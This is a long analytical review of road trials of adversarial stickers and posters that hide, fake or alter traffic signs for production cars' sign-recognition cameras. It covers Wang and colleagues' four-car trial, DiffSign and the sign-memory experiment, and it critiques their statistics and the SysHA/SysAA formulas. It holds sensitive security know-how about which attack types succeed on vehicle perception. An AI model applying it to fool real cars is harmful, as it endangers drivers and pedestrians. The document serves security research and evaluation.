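*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, the FTE paper, describes the first trial covered here that set out to hide a sign. It reports that a hiding attack and an untargeted misclassification attack both fooled the TSR of a new 2021 model, which it doesn't name.

A successful hiding attack is harder to confirm than a false sign on the display, because glare or an unsupported sign type can also leave the dashboard blank. As in the tests on detectors, a hiding trial therefore needs an unaltered sign as a control, tested in the same place on separate passes.

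In 2024, Sato and colleagues printed their NDD pictures and showed them to a Tesla Model 3, which detected 73% of them as stop signs. This rate is surprisingly high for pictures that nobody had optimized against a detector, and well above the averages that Ma and colleagues later measured for NDD on research detectors, with or without the word "STOP". The two groups used different prompts and conditions, so the difference doesn't mean that Tesla's detector is easier to fool. Here too, only pictures without a readable "STOP" clearly count as appearing attacks.

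### DiffSign on two brands

The 2025 trial of DiffSign followed a more careful procedure than most earlier trials. Ma and colleagues used two production cars from two leading brands. One car couldn't recognize stop signs, so the team mainly tested a pattern for a 5 km/h speed limit. On the other car, they also tested a pattern for a children-crossing sign to see whether the attack worked for another type of sign.

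The drives took place on a sunny afternoon. The team placed the patterns directly ahead of the car or off to one side, and drove past ten times in each scenario. An experimenter in the back seat watched the dashboard and the central screen, and counted a pass as a success if the false sign appeared. After each pass, the team moved the car away from the site to clear its memory, because a sign left over from one pass could be counted as a success on the next. The success rate was 97% across all passes. The false sign appeared after the car had driven past the pattern, as Wang and colleagues also saw with genuine speed limits.

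The paper reports this overall percentage without the underlying counts or separate results for each car, sign and position. The description of the trial also omits the cars' speed. The percentage probably reflects one or two failures in a few dozen passes. Two signs in two positions with ten passes each would make 40 passes, and 39 successes would be 97.5%. Three scenarios with ten passes each would make 30 passes, and 29 successes would be 96.7%.

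A more important omission from the road trial, as Ma and colleagues describe it, is a control poster that was not optimized to fool the detector. The 5 km/h pattern keeps much of the look of a speed limit sign, and a car might report a limit for many round graphics with a red border, optimized or not. In their digital tests, Ma and colleagues also generated speed limit pictures without using the detector's score, and these succeeded only 0.3% of the time. Driving the same cars past one of these pictures would have shown how much of the effect came from the optimization.

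The result still holds, because the cars repeatedly displayed signs that weren't there and the driver would have seen them. The explanation remains uncertain. If an ordinary poster produced the same reading, the cars would have a general problem with false detections, and an attacker wouldn't need DiffSign to exploit it.

The 97% is a share of whole passes, so it can't be compared directly with the similar figure of 97.7%, which is the share of frames in which the 5 km/h pattern worked on its own surrogate detector in sunshine. If a car accepts a sign after a few frames, a pattern that works in a much smaller share of frames could also succeed on nearly every pass.

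Ma and colleagues withheld the brand names because of responsible disclosure, and they do not report a reply from the makers. They acknowledge that two systems and two types of sign may not represent other vehicles. The trial also covered only the display, not whether either car would have slowed down for the false limit.

### Why a success on one car says little about others

Together, the trials cover several makes, but they differ in what the researchers tried and in what they observed.

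| Trial | Car or unit | Attack | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgulis and colleagues, 2019 | Unnamed car | Misclassification | False limit or frozen TSR |
| Nassi and colleagues, 2019 | Renault Captur with Mobileye 630 PRO | Projected sign | False limit displayed |
| Nassi and colleagues, 2020 | Tesla Model X, Mobileye 630 | Projected or very brief sign | Tesla stopped, Mobileye reported the sign |
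| McAfee, 2020 | Tesla Model S and Model X from 2016 | Misclassification | 85 displayed, car accelerated under cruise control |
| FTE, 2022 | Unnamed 2021 model | Hiding and misclassification | TSR fooled |
| NDD, 2024 | Tesla Model 3 | Appearing | Pictures detected as stop signs |
| Ma and colleagues, 2025 | Two unnamed brands | Appearing | False sign displayed |

Only one of the seven trials included a hiding attack. This may be partly because a false sign has to be recognized only briefly, and it may also reflect what researchers chose to test. The only two effects on driving were in Teslas. One depended on an experimental stop sign function and the other on an early version of the cruise control.

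Repeated success on a car shows that the attack can work on that car. In 2017, some researchers still argued that real driving conditions would defeat these attacks altogether. One working example is enough to refute that claim, but it doesn't show how many cars are vulnerable.

More passes by the same cars don't help estimate what share of car models the attack would fool. If DiffSign succeeded in 29 of 30 independent passes, a 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 83% to nearly 100%. But this interval would apply only to further passes by the same cars, past the same posters, in similar weather. The sample contains only two car models, and the researchers didn't choose them at random.

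The percentages from different trials aren't comparable either. Harman's 40% is a share of the printed signs, after screening had removed most of the designs. NDD's 73% is a share of pictures, and DiffSign's 97% is a share of passes with patterns the team had already selected. If a group printed 50 designs and only one worked, but it worked on every pass, the group could truthfully report success for 2% of designs or for 100% of passes with the selected design.

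Published demonstrations probably overstate how often these attacks work on production cars. Suppose a pattern works on one production model in five, and ten groups each try it on a single car. About two will succeed. If the other eight don't publish their failures, readers will see two trials, both successful. Nobody knows how many failed trials have gone unpublished, but researchers introducing a new attack have much more reason to report a success than a failure.

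The cars in the Harman, FTE and DiffSign trials are unnamed, so other researchers can't repeat the trials on the same models or find out whether a later software update removed the effect. Withholding the names does protect owners while a maker works on a fix.

The best available evidence on how well a successful attack transfers comes from attempts to repeat one on a different car model. McAfee's team tried the tape on the 2020 car, and Wang and colleagues tried a rebuilt version of FTE's hiding attack on four production models. Neither attack worked on any of these cars.

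## The controlled test of hiding attacks on four production models

The failed attempt to reproduce FTE's hiding attack was part of a larger trial by Wang and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Irvine. Earlier groups had shown that a pattern could fool one car. To test whether any published attack works on production cars in general, Wang and colleagues drove four recent models past altered signs in the same place and in similar light, with unaltered signs as controls. They concentrated on hiding attacks because a successful one prevents TSR from showing the driver the sign, which is the system's purpose.

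### Signs, cars and test site

The team looked for attacks likely to work on a car whose software the attacker can't inspect. Six earlier studies had used printed stickers or posters to hide or fake signs. Three of them had also shown that a hiding attack transferred to detectors it wasn't built for, so the team used the methods from those three, RP2, SIB and FTE.

Wang and colleagues used their own rebuilt versions of all three attacks, made with advice from the original researchers. When they repeated each paper's test, RP2 and FTE came close to their published rates and SIB exceeded its published rate. If an attack failed on the cars, poor copying is therefore unlikely to be the reason. They attribute the remaining differences from the published rates mostly to settings and real-world footage that they couldn't copy exactly.

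That check used the original surrogates, YOLO v2 for RP2 and YOLO v3 for SIB. For the cars, the team built every attack twice, once on YOLO v5 and once on Faster R-CNN, to cover one-stage and two-stage detectors. The check is therefore better evidence about the methods than about the strength of each printed pattern.

The two signs were a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. Three attack methods and two surrogate models gave six altered versions of each sign. The team borrowed or rented four test cars, but the paper lists five models so that readers can't match results to makers: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. One of the five is a decoy. The team labeled the test cars C1 to C4. C1 reads only stop signs, C3 and C4 read only speed limits, and C2 reads both. That makes five pairs of car and sign, or 30 combinations with the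 six altered versions. The team drove each combination three times, and each pair three times with the unaltered sign, for 105 approaches in all.

The team ran the tests on the roof of a parking structure, with no other cars or people present. They placed the signs as US traffic law requires and worked on sunny afternoons between 1 and 4 pm, using a light meter to keep every test between 25,000 and 30,000 lux. Each run began about 50 m from the sign, too far away for the car to detect an unaltered one. The car drove at 5 mph, the speed limit on the roof. Each approach lasted more than 20 seconds, so the camera had far more chances to detect the sign than it would on a normal road.

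Keeping the light constant makes the runs comparable, but it also limits the results to bright daylight. In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, the FTE hiding attack worked best in sun. Under cloud, it succeeded in as few as 50% of frames at some distances and angles.

### One result per approach

Researchers can't measure a per-frame success rate from the dashboard, because production cars time their displays to suit the driver. C2, C3 and C4 showed a speed limit only when they were halfway past the sign, and C2 showed the stop sign symbol in advance and kept it on.

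Wang and colleagues therefore judged each approach once. An attack on a speed limit sign failed if the car displayed the correct limit as it passed the sign, and an attack on a stop sign failed if the symbol appeared at any time before the car passed the sign. They counted all other attacks as successes.

Under this rule, an attack would also succeed if the display showed a wrong number, but it would fail if the stop sign appeared even in the last two meters. The rule made sense on the roof, because a car at 5 mph can stop almost on the spot. On a road with a 30 mph limit, it would count some warnings as successful detections even though they came too late for the driver to use. The results table doesn't include the distance at which the stop sign appeared, so some of the failed attacks may have delayed the display considerably.

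The rule also covers only what the car displays. The trial didn't test whether any of the cars would brake or change speed because of a sign.

### Two combinations that worked

The cars displayed the unaltered sign in all 15 control runs. In 28 of the 30 combinations, they also displayed the altered sign every time. In the other two, the RP2 pattern built on Faster R-CNN and the SIB pattern built on YOLO v5 each hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. Both attacks failed on the same car and sign when built on the other surrogate. FTE failed in all ten of its combinations, and no pattern hid the speed limit sign from any car.

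The two successes are very unlikely to be accidents. C2 displayed the stop sign in the 15 other runs, three with the unaltered sign and 12 with the other four patterns. If the six blank displays had fallen at random among the 21 runs, the chance that they would cover all three runs for each of two signs is about 1 in 2,600. The team probably drove the three runs for each sign one after another, because changing signs took time, so glare could have spoiled all three. But glare would have had to do this twice, each time with an altered sign. The four failed patterns also suggest that covering part of the sign isn't enough to hide it.

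Published transfer rates did not predict which patterns would work. RP2 had the lowest published rate of the three methods, while FTE had the highest and hid nothing. Published results did not predict the better surrogate either. When Zhao and colleagues tested SIB outdoors, hiding patterns built on Faster R-CNN fooled other detectors in 58% to 78% of frames, compared with 9% to 46% for those built on YOLO v3. On C2, however, the SIB pattern built on a YOLO model worked and the one built on Faster R-CNN didn't. Two successes are too few to establish a rule.

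It is unknown why C2's stop sign was vulnerable. Wang and colleagues suggest that the maker may have tuned the system's accuracy separately for each type of sign, or tried to reduce false alarms. The second explanation fits how detectors work, because displaying a sign only at high confidence reduces false alarms but also means a hiding attack doesn't have to lower the score as much. The team also mentions that new detector designs take a long time to reach production cars.

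FTE's complete failure contrasts with its earlier success on a 2021 car. That success is weak evidence because the FTE researchers had tried each attack only once, according to Wang and colleagues, who checked with them. The FTE researchers did run a control, in which the car displayed the limit after passing an unaltered sign. But they used a 40 km/h sign and manufactured the altered version to the normal specifications for material and size, whereas Wang and colleagues put stickers on US signs. Wang and colleagues' result is good evidence that FTE doesn't work on cars in general, but it doesn't show whether the attack would work again on the original car.

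A car might also get a sign from a map and display it even if the camera had missed it. Wang and colleagues rule this out because the signs stood only temporarily on a parking roof, where no map would show them. They also found no evidence of map use in the manuals and websites of 12 of the 13 brands that offer TSR, including all the brands they tested.

This argument works well for the 28 failures, but less well for the two successes. If C2 uses a map, its software might have dropped a weak detection because the map showed no stop sign on the roof. At a real intersection, the map might have supported the detection. The control runs rule out only the simplest version of this problem, in which the car ignores every sign missing from its map.

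### Comparing 6.67% with 51.6%

The attacks succeeded in two of 30 combinations, or 6.67%, and in the same share of runs (6 of 90). Wang and colleagues compare this rate with 51.6%, the average transfer rate in the three original papers, and describe the drop as almost an order of magnitude. But the two figures measure different things, because the 51.6% is an average of three shares of video frames, all from research detectors.

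Those three shares were also measured in different ways. RP2's comes from one outdoor test by Eykholt and colleagues, which used one detector and 249 frames. SIB's is the average of eight outdoor results on several detectors. FTE's is the average across four detectors for a 40 km/h sign.

In a car with spatial memorization, one short run of detections can defeat a hiding attack that works in most frames. The attack's success rate per approach would then be lower than its rate per frame, even if the car's detector were no harder to fool than a research model. The drop from 51.6% to 6.67% therefore doesn't measure how much more robust the cars' detectors are.

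The team's own measurements allow a closer comparison. Their rebuilt attacks hid the stop sign in an average of 39.1% of frames on six research detectors. On the cars, 2 of the 12 stop sign combinations (17%) worked. The units still differ, but the sign and the methods are now the same, and the gap is much smaller.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that some commercial systems can be much more vulnerable than research models. Two patterns succeeded every time on C2, although the original papers reported transfer rates below 20% for RP2 and below 50% for SIB. This again compares success per approach with success per frame, and it uses only the best two of six patterns. The average across all six was 33% on C2's stop sign. The claim still has some support, because each of the two patterns had to prevent a usable detection for about 20 seconds to keep the display blank for the whole approach.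 That is harder than fooling a detector in most frames.

### How much three runs can establish

Three runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If an attack works on a share p of approaches, the chance that it fails three times in a row is (1 − p)³, which is still 5% when p is about 63%. Zero successes in three runs are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of up to about 63%. By the same calculation, three successes in three runs are compatible with a true rate as low as about 37%. The result for one combination in the table is therefore not enough to tell an attack that never works from one that works half the time.

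The 30 combinations are more informative together, because none gave a mixed result. An attack that works on 30% of approaches would give a mixed result, meaning one or two successes in three runs, about 63% of the time. If ten of the combinations had that success rate, the chance that none of those ten would give a mixed result would be about 1 in 20,000. Most of the true success rates are therefore probably close to 0% or 100%, at least under the conditions on the roof. All 54 attack runs on the speed limit sign failed, which puts the average success rate of those 18 combinations below about 5%.

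These calculations treat the runs as independent, but all three runs in a combination used the same printed pattern, the same car and nearly the same light. More runs under the same conditions would probably have given the same results, but runs on a cloudy day or with a different camera angle might not have.

The overall figure, 2 successes in 30 combinations, is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval would be roughly 1% to 22% if the combinations were independent draws from a larger population. They aren't independent, because six patterns share each pair of car and sign, and both successes came from the same pair. To estimate how many cars are vulnerable, we can count by car instead. At least one pattern worked on one of the four cars (25%, with an interval from under 1% to about 81%). For stop signs alone, at least one pattern worked on one of two cars.

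Wang and colleagues report that the 6.67% success rate is statistically significant, with p below 0.02 in four different tests. They don't state the null hypothesis, the assumed rate they tested it against, and the result depends on that rate. If the true rate were 50%, the chance of two or fewer successes in 30 would be less than one in a million. If it were 18.9%, RP2's published figure, the chance would be about 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

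They say that nobody can calculate significance for the single combinations because the results have no variance. This is true of tests that divide by the standard deviation, but exact binomial methods still work and give the limits of 63% and 37% above.

Their practical reason for stopping at three runs is stronger. Someone has to drive back to the starting point after each run and swap the sign for each new pattern. Testing 12 altered and two unaltered signs three times each took more than two hours per car. Thirty runs per sign, which statisticians often recommend, would take at least ten hours, and the light would change completely in that time. An indoor hall would solve this problem, but the team knew of no earlier study in the field that had used one, and they doubted it would reproduce outdoor conditions.

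The reply explains why the team didn't do 30 runs in one day, but the team had a light meter and a fixed range of brightness, so it could have added runs on other sunny afternoons. With ten runs per combination, if an attack had failed every time, the upper limit on its true success rate would have been 26% instead of 63%. Ma and colleagues later made ten runs per scenario in their trial of DiffSign, although with far fewer patterns.

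### How many cars the result covers

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the TSR systems sold in the United States in 2023. They divide all US sales of the five brands on their list, about 4.4 million vehicles, by the number of vehicles sold that year that could have had TSR, which they put at no more than 13.3 million. They write "at least" because some of the 13.3 million probably lacked TSR, and a smaller total would raise the percentage.

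But the 4.4 million is also a maximum, because it includes vehicles from the five brands that were sold without TSR, as well as the decoy brand, which the team didn't test. Leaving out the decoy would reduce the share to between 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it is. The largest problem is that the figure counts every model a brand sells, while the team drove only one model from each of four brands. Those four models must account for a much smaller share of sales.

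Results from one car model can apply to others that use the same camera and software. McAfee's tape fooled two Tesla models with the same Mobileye chip, but not a car with a newer Mobileye camera. A car's brand is therefore not enough to identify the system it contains. If carmakers share suppliers, the result could apply to more cars than the team tested, including other brands, but the four tested cars may also contain fewer than four independent systems.

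The trial still covers more of the market than any earlier test. By the same generous calculation, the earlier test of NDD on a Tesla Model 3 would represent at most 3.8% of systems. The new sample is more cautiously described as four popular recent models from different brands, which the team chose partly because it could borrow or rent them.

### Disclosure, publicity and later work

Wang and colleagues told the makers of all four cars about the results, including the maker of C2, the car whose stop sign display the two patterns had defeated. Under their agreement with the companies, they listed the five models without saying which was which. The paper reports no response from the makers and no fix, so owners of the five models can't tell whether their car is the vulnerable one, or whether a software update has since changed its behavior.

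The university's announcement was less cautious than the paper. UC Irvine (2025) said in March that researchers had shown for the first time that stickers on stop or speed limit signs can confuse self-driving vehicles and cause possibly hazardous driving. But none of the speed limit patterns had worked on any car, and the trial recorded only what ordinary consumer cars displayed. Harman and McAfee had fooled production cars with altered speed limit signs years earlier. The announcement, shortened from a longer university story, omits that 28 of the 30 combinations failed. It does quote Ningfei Wang, the study's lead author, as saying that spatial memorization makes hiding attacks harder.

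The closest follow-up is the DiffSign trial by Ma and colleagues, which shares two researchers with this one. They credit the earlier study with the idea of moving the car away after each pass. But they tested appearing attacks, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the hiding results. No independent group seems to have published a repeat of the hiding trial. A group could repeat it without knowing which car is C2 by testing all five models on the list.

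## The experiment on how long cars remember a sign

A car that shows a speed limit only when it is halfway past the sign must be showing it from memory, because by then the sign is beside the car and out of the windshield camera's view. A fraction of a second of memory would be enough for that. Wang and colleagues ran a separate experiment on their four test cars to measure how long the memory lasts.

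### Showing a sign and taking it away

The car stood still while the team showed it a sign for one or three seconds. They then removed the sign, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and drove the car past the empty spot. Any sign the display showed then had to come from memory, since the camera had nothing to detect.

The cars display stop signs and speed limits at different times, so the team used a different test for each. They counted a stop sign as remembered if its symbol stayed on through the wait and until the car reached the place where the sign had been. The dashboard shows nothing about a speed limit sign during the wait, so they counted it as remembered if the limit appeared as the car drove past that place.

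C2, C3 and C4 remembered the sign after every delay, including the one-minute delay. C1, which recognizes only stop signs, never did. In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues conclude that cars with this memory store both the type of sign and its location until they no longer need to react to it. The speed limit results are the best evidence that they store the location. These cars displayed the number 25 at the right place up to a minute after the sign was gone, whereas a car that stored only the number could have displayed it anywhere.

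Object tracking can't do this, because a tracker keeps an object for at most about three seconds after the last detection. The short limit makes sense because trackers also follow cars and pedestrians, whose predicted positions quickly become out of date. A sign stays where it is, so the car only has to track its own movement.

Tesla has given one reason for wanting a longer memory. In a talk transcribed as *Tesla AI day 2021*, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's Autopilot vision team, described a network that saves information from the cameras at short intervals, for example every 27 milliseconds. This helps when another car briefly blocks the view. But lane markings and signs can matter long after the cameras recorded them, and a memory organized by time may lose them while the car waits at a red light. Tesla therefore added a second store, which saves a new entry each time the car travels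 a fixed distance. Karpathy was describing how one maker predicts the layout of the road, so the talk isn't evidence about how C1 to C4 work.

The experiment tested the car's memory only while the car stood still. A memory that discards old entries by distance would keep a sign for a minute or an hour at a standstill, but might lose it after 100 m of driving. This limitation probably matters little for an attack on a single sign, because the car usually detects the sign within the last 50 m or so.

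The sign was also easier to detect because the car was standing still. In one second, a camera running at 30 frames a second gets 30 sharp, nearly identical images from a stationary car. At 30 mph, the car travels 13 m in that second, and the sign's size in the image keeps changing.

The shortest exposure the team tried was one second, so they treat it as an upper bound on the time a car needs to memorize a sign. The true time may be much shorter. In the billboard tests reported by Ben-Gurion University, less than half a second was enough to fool both systems. But those tests measured only whether the systems reacted, so they don't show that either system would have remembered the sign a minute later. The exact time matters because it sets how long a hiding attack can fail before the car stores the sign.

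The result for C1 rules out a memory of 20 seconds or more, but not a shorter one. At 30 mph, a five-second memory would last for the whole of the final 50 m, so C1 might behave just like the other three cars on an ordinary road. Even at the 5 mph of the roof trial, a car with a 15-second memory would remember a detected sign for more than 30 m.

Wang and colleagues describe spatial memorization as common in today's commercial systems, but finding it in three of four cars is limited support for that claim. Even if the team had chosen the cars at random, the 95% confidence interval for the share of systems with such a memory would run from about 19% to over 99%.

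### Every moment or any moment

Spatial memorization makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. To keep a stop sign off C2's display, a sticker has to work whenever the car could otherwise memorize the sign. If it fails for long enough at any distance, the car stores the sign, and hiding it after that has no effect. An appearing attack only has to work once for that long, and it still succeeds if the camera then loses the pattern. If the two attacks have the same success rate at each moment, hiding is harder unless both patterns always work or never work, in which case the attacks are equally hard.

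The drive past the empty spot also shows that a lack of new detections doesn't delete the memory. C2, C3 and C4 displayed the sign even though their cameras could see none. A false sign would presumably persist in the same way once the car had accepted it, although Wang and colleagues used only real signs in this experiment.

Road results fit this asymmetry. DiffSign's false signs appeared on 97% of passes, while the hiding attacks worked in two of 30 combinations. But DiffSign is also a newer method that transfers much better between research detectors, so it would probably have done better even on cars without a memory. No road trial so far has made the fairer comparison of testing a hiding pattern and an appearing pattern from the same method on the same car.

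Tracking produces a weaker form of the asymmetry, since a tracker opens a track after a few detections but deletes it only after a much longer run of misses. Jia and colleagues got around this with an attack that erases an object from the detector's output and adds a false box slightly to one side, which the tracker matches to the existing track. The track then drifts in the wrong direction, and the real object goes untracked until the tracker opens a new track for it. The attack succeeded nearly every time when it fooled three frames in a row, compared with at most 25% of the time for attacks that only erased the object.

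The researchers tested this attack on recorded driving videos and recalculated the pattern for each frame, which isn't possible with a printed sticker. The experiment therefore doesn't justify expecting the same result on a car's sign memory. Still, the attack is an exception to the rule that hiding must work at every moment, because it corrupts an existing memory instead of preventing one from forming.

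### How much memory explains

The results for stop signs suggest that memory is not the main reason why hiding attacks fail on production cars. If it were, the attacks should work best on the car without a lasting memory of signs, but the results show the opposite.

| Car | Remembered a sign for 20 seconds or more | Attacks that hid the stop sign | Attacks that hid the speed limit sign |
|---|---|---|---|
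| C1 | No | 0 of 6 | Car doesn't read this sign |
| C2 | Yes | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | Yes | Car doesn't read this sign | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | Yes | Car doesn't read this sign | 0 of 6 |

All six attacks failed on C1, and both successes were on C2, so memory can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues call it only a possible major factor.

Memory explains even less of the results for stop signs because of the scoring rule. If a car had no memory and its symbol came on only briefly at 30 m, the attack would still have counted as a failure. The ten failed combinations with stop signs would therefore probably have counted as failures without memory too. They show that the car detected the altered sign well enough to display it at some point in each approach, but not how long the symbol would have stayed on without memory.

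Memory could matter much more for speed limits. The cars display the limit only once the sign has left the camera's view, so a single good detection anywhere along the approach might be enough. All 18 combinations failed, as expected if memory defeats hiding attacks. But all three cars that read speed limits have the memory, so they can't be compared with a car that lacks it. The results would look the same if the cars' detectors had recognized the altered signs in every frame.

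### Other possible causes

The cars also run different networks from the ones the attackers used, trained on different images, and this difference alone can make an attack fail. When Ma and colleagues tested SIB's appearing pattern on single pictures, where memory plays no part, it mostly failed on detectors other than the one used to create it.

The results on C2 support the same conclusion. The car had the same memory, camera and software in all its stop sign runs, yet only two of the six patterns hid the sign. The difference most likely comes from how well each pattern transferred to the car's detector. This doesn't show that poor transfer also explains the failures on C1, where no pattern worked.

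C1 may accept detections at a lower confidence than C2 does, which would make signs harder to hide from it. Researchers could check this by gradually covering a stop sign with plain, unoptimized stickers. If C2 stopped displaying the sign when much less of it was covered, the cars would differ in their general sensitivity to damaged signs, and the attack patterns would explain less of the difference in attack results.

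Camera processing is another possible cause. According to Karpathy's talk, *Tesla AI day 2021*, Tesla's network received images of 1,280 by 960 pixels with 12 bits per value, whereas ordinary video usually has 8. The software also corrected each image for small differences in camera position between cars. Steps like these could weaken the fine detail that some patterns depend on. To test this, researchers could film the altered signs through a production car's camera and image processing, then run the footage through the surrogate detector. If the patterns still worked, camera processing would be an unlikely cause.

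Camera processing can't easily explain why C2 was vulnerable for one sign and not the other, since the same camera captured both. Tuning for particular signs might explain it, as Wang and colleagues suggested. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, a report on an earlier talk by Karpathy, describes the special attention Tesla gave to recognizing stop signs, which vary surprisingly in form and appearance. However, the attack patterns and display rules for the two signs also differed. To isolate the effect of tuning, a team would need patterns that perform equally well against both signs on research detectors.

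The most useful measurement would be the detector's output in each frame as the car drives past an altered sign. If the detector missed the sign in most frames but the display still showed it, the car's memory of a few correct detections would explain why the attack failed. If the detector found the sign in most frames, the attack did not transfer well to the car's detector. Recording this output would probably require the manufacturer's help.

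Without that help, a team could get part of the answer by repeating the memory experiment with an altered sign. The team would show the sign to the stationary car for one second at several distances and check each time whether the car remembered it. If C3 remembered the altered sign from only one distance, memory would be a good explanation for why the attack failed on that car. If it remembered the sign from every distance, the attack would have failed even without memory.

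### When a later reading contradicts the first

In the memory experiment, the team removed the sign and did not replace it. A misclassification attack, by contrast, can make the car get two different numbers from two readings of the same sign.

Suppose a pattern on a 35 mph sign makes the detector read 85 from far away but fails at close range. The driver sees 85 if the software keeps its first reading, and 35 if later readings replace earlier ones. A pattern that works only at close range gives the opposite results. The attacker would therefore need to control the first stable reading under one rule and the last under the other. Wang and colleagues leave open which rule the cars follow, so their analysis of hiding and appearing attacks doesn't directly apply to misclassification.

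Software could also keep the number it has read most often. The per-frame success rate would then be a fairly good guide to what the driver sees, unlike with the other two attacks on a car with spatial memorization.

Later readings may well count for more. The sign is larger in the image when the car is close, so the last readings are usually the most reliable. Karpathy described a Tesla network that can leave its stored information unchanged while another car blocks the view and update it once the view is clear. But he was explaining how the network maps the road, and a speed limit display may work differently.

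A small change to the memory experiment could settle the question for a given car. The team would put a 25 mph sign in front of the stationary car, replace it with a 35 mph sign in the same spot, remove that sign, and drive past the spot. They would then repeat the test with the signs in reverse order, in case the car uses the lower limit regardless of order.

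## Calculating whole-approach success from frame-by-frame rates

Without a production detector's output, researchers can use per-frame rates to estimate how often an attack would succeed over a whole approach. Wang and colleagues propose two formulas for a car with spatial memorization, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks.

### From distance bands to segments

The formulas need three facts about the car and the road. The detection range d is the distance over which the camera can detect the sign, and v is the car's speed. The memorizing time t is the shortest time for which the detector must find a sign before the car stores it. In that time the car travels v·t, so the approach contains

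m = d / (v·t)

stretches of road, or segments, in which the car has time to store the sign. For a range of 30 m, a speed of 30 mph (13.4 m/s) and a memorizing time of one second, m is about 2.24. A slower car has more segments, and so does a car that stores signs more quickly.

Suppose an attack works in segment i of m with probability pᵢ, and the segments are independent. A hiding attack must work in every segment, so it succeeds over the whole approach with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ. An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ).

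Researchers publish rates for distance bands, such as the six 5 m bands between 0 and 30 m, and not for segments. With n bands, each band contains m/n segments, so the formulas raise each band's rate to that power:

SysHA = ∏ (f_HA,i)^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − f_AA,i)^(m/n)

The symbol ∏ means the product over all the bands, from i = 1 to n. With 12 segments and six bands, each band contains two segments, so the formula squares each band's rate. With only three segments, each band contains half a segment, so the formula takes the square root of the rate.

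SysHA also equals the geometric mean of the band rates (the nth root of their product) raised to the power m. The geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary average, and it falls further below the average as the rates differ more. A hiding attack that fails badly at one distance therefore scores much lower than a steady attack with the same average. For appearing attacks, the formula uses the geometric mean of the failure rates, so uneven rates raise the score. An appearing pattern that works very well at one distance and poorly elsewhere scores higher than a steady one with the same average.

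For example, RP2 on its own surrogate hid the stop sign in 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100% of frames, from the nearest distance band to the farthest. The arithmetic mean is 56.8%, but the geometric mean is 43.2%. For a car at 30 mph with a range of 30 m and a memorizing time of one second, SysHA is 0.432 to the power 2.24, or about 15%. If the memorizing time is half a second, the exponent m doubles to 4.47 and SysHA falls to about 2%.

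Only the manufacturers know t, so Wang and colleagues average over 20 values from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph, the most common limits on roads with stop signs. They report an average of 6.6% for RP2, but putting the published band rates into the formula as written gives 4.9%. At longer memorizing times a segment is longer than a 5 m band, and the team probably averaged the bands within each segment before multiplying. That would raise the estimates for hiding attacks and lower those for appearing attacks. For example, one appearing pattern worked in every frame between 5 and 10 m, so its SysAA should be exactly 100% because one factor in the product is zero, but the paper reports 98.2%. The difference is small for RP2 and doesn't change the conclusion, but anyone comparing a new attack with the published scores would need to use the same procedure.

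### Why appearing scores at least as high as hiding

If a hiding attack and an appearing attack have the same rate in every band, SysAA is at least as high as SysHA whenever the approach contains at least one full segment. To see why, let A be the geometric mean of the rates f₁, …, fₙ and B the geometric mean of the failure rates 1 − f₁, …, 1 − fₙ. Then SysHA is A^m and SysAA is 1 − B^m, so the claim is that

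A^m + B^m ≤ 1.

Wang and colleagues start their proof with the product of all the sums fᵢ + (1 − fᵢ), which equals 1 because each sum equals 1. Expanding this product gives only nonnegative terms, including the product of all the rates and the product of all the failure rates, so those two add up to at most 1. This proves the case m = n, in which each band contains exactly one segment and the exponents disappear. It doesn't cover other values of m, such as 2.24 segments with six bands.

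Most of the remaining proof follows from Mahler's inequality, which states that the geometric mean of sums is at least as large as the sum of the separate geometric means. Here every sum fᵢ + (1 − fᵢ) is 1, so A + B ≤ 1, where A is the geometric mean of the fᵢ and B is that of the 1 − fᵢ. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power of 1 or more never makes it larger, so A^m + B^m ≤ A + B ≤ 1 for every m ≥ 1.

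Below m = 1 the claim is false. For a single band with f = 0.5 and m = 0.5, SysHA is the square root of 0.5, or 71%, while SysAA is only 29%. The car drives through the whole detection range in less time than it needs to store a sign, so hiding would succeed without any attack and appearing would be impossible. With a range of 30 m and a memorizing time of one second, this happens above 67 mph. Most cameras probably detect large highway signs from farther away than 30 m, so the exception may rarely matter.

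The gap between the attacks grows quickly with the number of segments. If each attack succeeds half the time in each segment, two segments give a SysHA of 25% and a SysAA of 75%, a difference of 50 percentage points. Five segments give 3.1% and 96.9%, a difference of 93.8 points.

### A share of frames is not a chance per segment

The formulas treat a share of frames as the chance that an attack works throughout a segment, but the two can be very different. At 20 frames a second, the rate Wang and colleagues assume, a one-second segment contains 20 frames. Suppose the car stores a sign only after 20 detections in a row, and an attack hides the sign in half of the frames at random. The chance of 20 straight detections is about one in a million. The car would almost never store the sign, so the attack would nearly always succeed, yet SysHA gives a success rate of only 21%.

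The formula is correct if all the frames within a segment succeed or fail together and different segments are independent. The first assumption is a reasonable approximation, because neighboring frames show the sign at almost the same size and angle. But no property of a printed pattern makes the outcomes in one segment independent of those in the next.

*The missing link* (2021), a paper on how to argue that a self-driving car's perception is safe enough, explains when errors in different frames are independent. In its example, a car gets an oncoming vehicle's position wrong in several frames, misjudges its speed, and turns left across traffic. If rain caused the errors, they can be treated as independent. If the vehicle's reflective surface caused them, the same problem will continue in every frame. The paper therefore allows a different formula for each type of cause when linking single-frame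 errors to a dangerous sequence. A pattern on a stop sign is more like the reflective surface than the rain, because it stays on the sign for the whole approach.

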